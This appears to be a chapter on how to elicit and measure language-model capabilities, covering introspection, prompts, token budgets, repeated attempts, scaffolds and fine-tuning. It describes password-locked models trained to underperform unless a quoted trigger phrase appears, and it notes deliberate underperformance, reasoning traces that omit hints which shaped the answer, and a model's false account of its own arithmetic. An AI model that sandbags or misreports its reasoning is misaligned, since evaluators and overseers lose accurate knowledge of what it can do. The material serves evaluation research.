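*Looking Inward* (2024) reported evidence of privileged access in language models. The researchers fine-tuned model A to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character it would write. They then trained model B on the same facts about A's behaviour, but A still predicted its own behaviour better than B did.

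Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that A may instead have an advantage simply because A and B are different models. Suppose a Londoner's judgements about which sentences sound natural match her own speech better than they match a Glaswegian's. They might match her twin sister's speech just as well, so the match does not show that she has examined her own habits.

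Song and colleagues therefore compared each model with others as similar to it as possible. Their 21 open models included copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For each pair of sentences, they used Hu and Levy's two methods. They took the difference between the sentences' log probabilities as the model's direct preference, and its answer to a question as its stated preference.

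Let $M_A$ be the preferences that model A gives when asked, $D_A$ its direct preferences, and $D_B$ the direct preferences of a near-twin, B. If A has privileged access, the correlation $r$ across sentence pairs should satisfy

$$r(M_A,D_A)>r(M_A,D_B)$$

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. Some of its items were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no correct answer for the models to agree on.

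Misunderstanding the questions cannot fully explain this result, because every model judged the sentences better than chance. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better on the questions than on the probability comparison, the reverse of what Hu and Levy mostly found in smaller and older models. Yet on the pairs where the models disagreed with one another, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

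The model had to say which sentence was better English, not which one it would be more likely to write. A model could answer correctly from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such answers are a poor measure of those probabilities, but weaker evidence against introspection in general.

The same kind of comparison weakens another apparent case of self-knowledge. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model correctly identified its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models in later tests judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models. High temperatures produce odder text, so anyone who reads the sentence can make a reasonable guess.

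### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

A model can get the right answer but give a wrong account of how it got there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, made up of units called features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They then traced which features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

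The model computes the sum along two paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

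When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said it had used the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the longer conversation and found the same two paths behind the answer. The description was partly right, because the model did look up the last digit of 6 plus 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying.

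Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Training shaped whatever internal process produced correct sums, while the model's explanations imitate the ones people write. People can also misreport how they reached a decision, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977.

The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. The interpretable copy only approximates the model, and the method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. But they checked part of the mechanism in the original model. One prompt required the year of a journal volume, which the model found by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

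In the addition example, the model gave its answer before it wrote any working. A model that writes out the carrying step first may use it, but written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

An evaluator should therefore grade the answer and the explanation separately. The answer 95 is correct even though the explanation is wrong, and a model that explains its answer well may not have used the method it describes.

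### What models can report about themselves

Some self-reports are more accurate. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal mechanisms that track whether it knows something. When they asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an apparently made-up name, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about him without the chat format, it guessed pickleball. Whether the model acknowledged that it didn't know thus depended on the prompt.

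Models can also describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices or write insecure code, and the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may have linked such behaviour with descriptions of it. If so, the models could have given the right description without examining themselves.

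A stronger test changes something inside the model and checks whether its report changes too. In concept injection, researchers steer the model with a vector for a concept and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Kaddour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models have a limited but functional awareness of their internal states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) builds on it and, as its title indicates, concludes that the ability does not depend on which concept is injected. A model that detects a disturbance without knowing its content would be of little help to an evaluator. The same paper mentions evidence that models may suppress the signal in their answers even when it is visible in their output probabilities.

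Training can improve a model's reports about itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report simple signals in their own activity. The parts of the network that detect injected anomalies also helped to report signals that arose naturally. The paper leaves open whether untrained models have privileged access to their own states. As a test, it proposes training a different model to predict the same responses.

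Even if a model explains its own activity better than another model can, it might not be introspecting in the ordinary sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the model has an easier task because the activity is already in the format it uses, while another model would have to learn to translate it. This objection matters for claims about the nature of introspection, but it matters less to an evaluator, who could use an accurate report however the model produced it.

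The narrow range of these reports is a bigger problem for measuring capabilities. In *Looking Inward*, models failed to predict features of their longer replies, perhaps because they could not simulate a long reply internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. A difficult programming or research task involves far more steps than the short replies the models could predict.

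### Politeness, personas and money

Some users add encouragement or a persona such as "world-class physics expert" to their prompts, hoping for a better answer. Two reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested such additions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared a polite request with an order in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) assigned personas in *Playing Pretend*. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised models money for correct answers.

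| Study | Models | Material | Repetitions | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues: request or order | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | GPQA Diamond | 100 per question | Little or none |
| Basil and colleagues: personas | Six from OpenAI and Google | 198 GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions | 25 per question | No reliable gain from expert personas |
| Belotti and colleagues: money | 23 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Eight tasks, such as sudoku and adding numbers | 20 per task | None detected |

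The polite prompt began "Please answer the following question" and the commanding one "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 60 points between the two, with the polite prompt doing better on some questions and the commanding one on others. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the largest differences. But the effects cancelled out over the whole benchmark, as those of other rewordings often do.

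None of the expert personas reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. They generally didn't help on MMLU-Pro either. The main exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose by 8.9 points with the engineering persona, for example. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain. However, it improved by 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond when told to be a young child, which is hard to explain as greater effort or expertise. Basil and colleagues treat both results as quirks of the models, and with so many comparisons, chance may explain some of the gains.

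Personas could hurt performance more easily than help it. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse when given the persona of a layperson, a young child or a toddler. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the persona of an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Harding and Sharadin would discard those refusals instead of counting them as wrong answers.

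Belotti and colleagues used tasks that economists had designed to measure effort in people, such as counting the zeros in a grid. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did telling the models to behave like human participants. The models solved every addition problem, but they got only 25 per cent of the sudokus and 27 per cent of the counting tasks right, which left room for improvement. With 3,680 runs per condition, the experiment could probably have detected an average change of about three percentage points. It could easily have missed a change in one model on one task, because each such pairing had only 20 runs.

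Emotional appeals had little more effect. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that encouragement written by people raised accuracy by 2.2 per cent, while angry remarks lowered it by 0.1 per cent. Angry remarks and orders are not quite threats, so these experiments do not directly test whether threats work.

### What "trying" means for a model

A person who expects a reward may concentrate harder, spend longer on a problem and check the answer. A standard language model runs the same layers for every token, whether or not the prompt mentions money. A promised reward can affect its output only as part of the text it responds to. For example, the promise can make a refusal less likely or lead the model to write more reasoning before it answers.

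Belotti and colleagues' experiment left little room for extra reasoning. They had already set models with adjustable reasoning to high effort, and they capped each reply, including the reasoning, at 2,048 tokens. Their result is good evidence that promising money does not improve answers under those conditions, but it does not show what a model would do if it could reason for longer.

These experiments suggest that models answering ordinary questions have no general reserve of effort that a tip or a polite request would release. They do not show that a model always attempts the task the evaluator has in mind. A model playing a toddler may get a physics question wrong because a toddler would, so its answer is poor evidence of what it knows about physics. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, and asking it to try harder may then not reveal what it can do.

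## Reasoning budgets, repeated attempts and scaffolds

A larger token budget, a second attempt, and software that lets a model run programs and keep notes all give the model more computation to work with, which a promise of money does not. In tests from 2026, such changes moved some scores by tens of points.

### Why written steps help

Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps pairs of cups 200 times. A model that has to name the final cup immediately must follow all 200 swaps while it computes a single token. Each of its layers, say 80 of them, can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of operations it can do one after another is fixed, however many swaps there are. If the model instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, every new token starts another pass through all 80 layers with the latest position already in the input, so the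 model only has to work out one swap at a time.

A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can run up to $(T+1)L$ layers in sequence, compared with $L$ if it answers immediately. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 80,000 instead of 80.

Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each token they write extends what they can compute. The single-pass limit assumes a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. Experiments are consistent with the theory. In one, telling models to think step by step was alone enough to raise scores substantially. In another, researchers traced the computation and found that models do use the steps they have written.

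Asking a model to work step by step doesn't give it any information about the answer, so it is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. If the stated conditions allow a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and it fails only when it must answer immediately, then it has the ability.

### The token budget as a test setting

Reasoning models write such steps without being told to, and the evaluator decides how many tokens they may use. On longer tasks, the budget covers everything the model reads and writes over many calls. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When a conversation grew too long, their software replaced the earlier part with a summary.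 A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt.

The table shows the average gain for six OpenAI and Anthropic models when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the maximum tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
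| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench scores barely changed with a token budget 600 times as large, so a shortage of tokens was not limiting the models there. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are weaker evidence that tokens were not the limit, because the usual budgets were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in July 2026, reports a rise of about 25 per cent on those two benchmarks when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

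Tests of hacking skills show a steadier effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes experiments the institute ran with Irregular, a security company. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

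The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon on cyber tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Low budgets reduce success most on long tasks, because a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

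AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some comparisons, even though the cap makes all the models look weaker. AISI explains that without it, the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their horizons.

Readers often cannot tell which setting produced a score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic articles that evaluate language models. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off.

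### Evidence that more reasoning does not help

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for higher reasoning settings. The leaderboard, HAL, tests agents, which are models in scaffolds that let them act over many steps. Its nine benchmarks include web browsing, programming and customer service. Raising the reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark that the researchers tested.

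The abstract describes this as more reasoning reducing accuracy in most runs, although the 21 include ties. Even without ties, the evidence for harm would be weak. If the setting made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the higher setting would do worse in 21 or more of the 36 about one time in five. The result does show that this amount of extra reasoning gave no reliable benefit, but the amount was modest. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues allowed for each call.

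*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified three errors in HAL's results for TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL's maintainers reproduced the errors and added notices to the leaderboard. The errors probably do not change the overall finding, because TAU-bench Airline is only one of the nine benchmarks.

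A newer benchmark, *InfoOrgBench* (2026), found a result in the same direction as HAL's. It tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into an ordered hierarchy. With high reasoning effort, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra changed by −1.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). However, the model used only 12 per cent more tokens, so this is a weak test of the effect of extra reasoning. A label such as "high" does not fix how much reasoning a model does, so evaluators should report the number of tokens it used.

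AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. That would explain why the extra tokens helped so little on HealthBench.

### Counting repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend a budget on several separate attempts. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance $p$ of success, then

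$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 2 per cent chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent.

In practice, the evaluator does not know $p$. She runs $n$ attempts, sees $c$ successes and has to estimate pass@k from those. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator for this, which requires at least $k$ attempts:

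$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. If one of three attempts succeeded, two of the three possible pairs include the successful one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 67 per cent.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ is simpler but gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose $p$ is 50 per cent and the evaluator makes two attempts, so the true pass@2 is 75 per cent. She will see zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The simpler method gives estimates of 0, 75 and 100 per cent respectively, for a probability-weighted average of 62.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0, 100 and 100 per cent, for an average of 75 per cent.

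For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each problem and average the results. A success rate of 2 per cent over 100 problems could mean that the model has a 2 per cent chance on every problem, in which case pass@100 is 87 per cent. It could also mean that the model always solves two of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case pass@100 is 2 per cent.

### When a rare success counts as an ability

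If a model has a 2 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, 100 attempts produce on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones. If a program can recognise a right answer, it can discard the rest, and the user gets a solution 87 per cent of the time. Cyberattacks often allow this kind of checking, because the attacker can see whether a break-in worked. In those cases, pass@k describes something the model can be used to do, and a safety evaluator should take it seriously.

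Without a checker, someone who picks one of the 100 answers at random still has a 2 per cent chance of being right, so a high pass@k doesn't show that the ability is usable. It is also misleading when the first failure does lasting damage, such as when an agent sends money to the wrong account.

In *InfoOrgBench*, picking the best of three runs by comparing each with the reference answer raised the score by 4.5 points. Combining the three runs without the reference made little difference, changing the score by −0.2 points with one method and +0.5 with another.

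McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of a checker by telling models in one condition whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first then raised the score by 25.2 points. When the models received only an acknowledgement, the gain was 9.3 points. Even the smaller gain relies on a lenient scoring rule, which counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

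The same statistic is central to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones appear more often.

### Unsolved problems with a proof checker

Mathematics has checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised the conjectures, and all were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

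GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds, and the total rose to five. All these attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
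| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures received 172 completed attempts without a single solution, so success depended heavily on the problem. Given the table, it looks far too optimistic to expect ten attempts at each problem to solve about half of them, as the overall rate of 14 successes in 192 attempts would predict if it applied equally to every problem. But a few failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem. If GPT-6 Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving some conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

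*FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the benchmark, describes a run in which the budget alone decided whether one result counted. The software charged GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices, about half its own, so failed attempts ran to between $545 and $572. The model disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this out of the official score because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a limit of $410, the score would have been three. The budget shown to the model was also wrong, so it may have paced its work badly.

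Lean makes repeated attempts meaningful, but writing in it is an auxiliary task demand, separate from finding the argument. When another OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, its argument was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit before translating the argument into Lean.

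By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The solutions show that more of the problems could be solved than the $300 test suggested, but not that GPT-6 Astra could have solved them on that budget.

### The parts of a scaffold

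Scaffolds combine several components that affect scores in different ways. Tools let the model hand off work that it does unreliably, such as long calculations. Memory, often a file of notes, keeps information that the model would otherwise lose. Context management controls what stays in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. For example, truncation deletes the oldest messages, while compaction replaces them with a summary.

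A scaffold can split a task among several calls to a model, each of which sees only its own part. Adamczewski and Bloom's agent could delegate work this way, and it also had a memory and a to-do list. They included these features with future models in mind, although the features had made no difference compared with a basic agent in an earlier test on other open conjectures.

Voting runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five votes will be right 68 per cent of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 32 per cent of the time. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right, so it would nearly always eliminate an answer that appears in 2 per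 cent of attempts.

Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, doing so in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repairs and 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of research papers. Claude models did better with one of two web-browsing scaffolds, and OpenAI models did better with the other.

A scaffold can also leak the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that one built for TAU-bench Airline included questions from the test among its solved examples, and discarded its results.

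### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. If $M_n$ is the smallest number of moves, then

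$$M_n = 2M_{n-1}+1 = 2^n-1$$

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others and asked them to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved small puzzles but almost never solved one with eight disks, which takes 255 moves. Accuracy fell to zero on still harder puzzles. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Including the algorithm in the prompt did not prevent the collapse. The team concluded that such models have a fundamental limit on reasoning.

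Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model could write. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, too many to list within the models' output limits, and some replies broke off with a remark that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the models wrote correct programs.

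Output length is a good explanation for the failures at 15 disks but not for those at eight, where the list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. The program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise whose solution the models had surely seen in training. It shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out, which is what the Apple team had tested.

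Small errors are another possible cause. The Apple team counted a solution as correct only if every move was right. If each move has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and the model never corrects itself, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2^n-1}$$

A model that gets 0.1 per cent of moves wrong solves a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36 per cent of the time. With 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, its chance is less than one in $10^{455}$. The model is equally good at each move in both cases, so a collapse in the overall score does not show that its method breaks down on larger puzzles. At eight disks, however, the same model would still succeed 77 per cent of the time. To fail almost every time at that size, it would need an error rate above 1 per cent, which is high for such a simple rule.

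Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a scaffold to deal with such errors. They split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves. Each call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini received the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The software threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead. If all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the chance that the right one reaches a lead of $k$ votes first is

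$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k}}$$

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, requiring a lead of two votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, so the whole solution succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. A lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a billion and raises the chance of success to 99.9 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and voting cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

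The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is strong evidence that unreliable calls to a language model can be combined into a reliable system. The result does not refute the Apple team's claim about reasoning, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule and divided up the task themselves, which meant GPT-4.1 mini never had to plan more than one move at a time.

### Two harnesses for one model

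ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took, so it is not simply the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

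| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The run that scored 99.9 per cent was also cheaper, at about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had described the likely cause five weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an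 interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the technology site's own earlier coverage, explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

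Other companies have since reported similar jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the company's own scaffold, compared with 30.16 per cent without it. The higher score seems to come from the 25 public games and the lower one from the leaderboard's unpublished games, so the difference between them does not measure the scaffold's effect. The scaffold also let the model write and run programs, and the model wrote 734 of them.

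### Does the score belong to the model or the system?

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a score cannot be divided into the model's share and the scaffold's share, because the effect of the scaffold depends on the reasoning effort, and vice versa. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 80.5 points at low effort but only 35.9 at maximum effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter.

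A better approach is to ask what the scaffold contributes. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and only gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra must have worked out the rules itself, so the 99.9 per cent result is good evidence of what the model can do when it can remember its reasoning. Examiners don't need to state this condition for people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, the scaffold contained the solution method, so the million-move result shows what the model and scaffold can do together.

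Programming tools fall somewhere in between. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fights and moving guards, and the computer carried out the searches. ARC Prize treats such scores as the combined performance of model and tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

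An evaluator can check how much a scaffold contributes to a score by running it with a much weaker model. If the score barely changes, the scaffold accounts for most of it.

The purpose of the test determines which score matters. To judge what a well-funded group could do with a released model, an evaluator needs the score of the best system that group could build, with its budget and number of attempts. To compare two models, she needs to give both the same budget. A shared scaffold can put one model at a disadvantage, just as a shared prompt can. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score for this reason.

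## Fine-tuning a model to show what it can do

Prompts, steering and scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged, but an evaluator with access to the weights can train the model on the task and test it again. Because training does not depend on finding the right words, it can bring out an ability that prompts miss. It directly raises the probability of good answers, and it can remove a habit, such as refusing, that no known prompt overcomes. It can also change which parts of the input a model attends to, as it did in Petrov and colleagues' sorting model.

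### Demonstrations and rewards

Evaluators can choose between two main kinds of training, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes by where the answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers, often from experts). Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and gives each one a reward.

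In supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the demonstrated answers more probable. If $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ is the demonstrated answer, the program minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Training on demonstrations raises the probability of the demonstrated answer even if the model initially gives it a probability of one in a billion, so the model never has to produce a good answer by itself.

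Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and that the model currently answers correctly with probability $p$. In the simplest version of the method, the average change to the weights is proportional to

$$p\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ is correct}\big]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. The formula describes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own right answers, with the updates scaled by $p$. If the model never answers correctly, it has nothing to learn from. Researchers call this a failure of exploration.

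### A hidden ability of known size

An evaluator cannot tell from a model's scores how much ability an elicitation method has missed. To judge the method, she needs a model whose hidden ability she already knows, and researchers have found few natural examples. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made their own, which they called password-locked models. They built each one in three steps:

1. They trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to do a task as well as they could. Its way of answering is the strong policy.
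2. They trained a weaker model to imitate the strong one. Its answers, the weak policy, are real attempts at the task but usually poor ones.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on both sets of answers. When the prompt contained the password, the target was the strong policy's answer. Otherwise, it was the weak policy's answer.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help with the task. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would respond only to the right one. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

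| Task | Locked model | Weak model | Problems | Best demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | 3,837 | GPT-4's answers |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | 12,500 | GPT-4's answers |
| Explaining a bug | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | 3,726 | Reference explanations |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | 15,439 | Correct answers |

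For MMLU, the correct answers also served as the strong policy. Each question's prompt included one correctly answered example, so the locked model had learned to answer badly even after seeing a correct answer.

Because the score with the password is known, an evaluator can calculate how much of the hidden performance a method recovers:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}}-s_{\text{locked}}}$$

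If a model scores 20 per cent when locked, 60 with the password and 50 after fine-tuning, the recovery is 75 per cent.

### How few demonstrations it takes

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Recovering most of it on MMLU took a few hundred. On bug explanation, the model's score levelled off well below its score with the password when the demonstrations were reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong policy's own explanations instead, the model came very close to its score with the password.

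They suggest that a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. As a rough calculation, suppose each of a program's 200 tokens is on average 10 per cent more probable under the strong policy than under the weak one. The whole program is then about 190 million times more probable under the strong policy, so training on it strongly favours that way of answering. If the right letter on a multiple-choice question is twice as probable under the strong policy, it takes about 28 questions to reach the same ratio. That is far fewer than the few hundred needed for MMLU. Memorisation probably explains much of the difference, because a model can memorise a few dozen letters without changing how it answers other questions.

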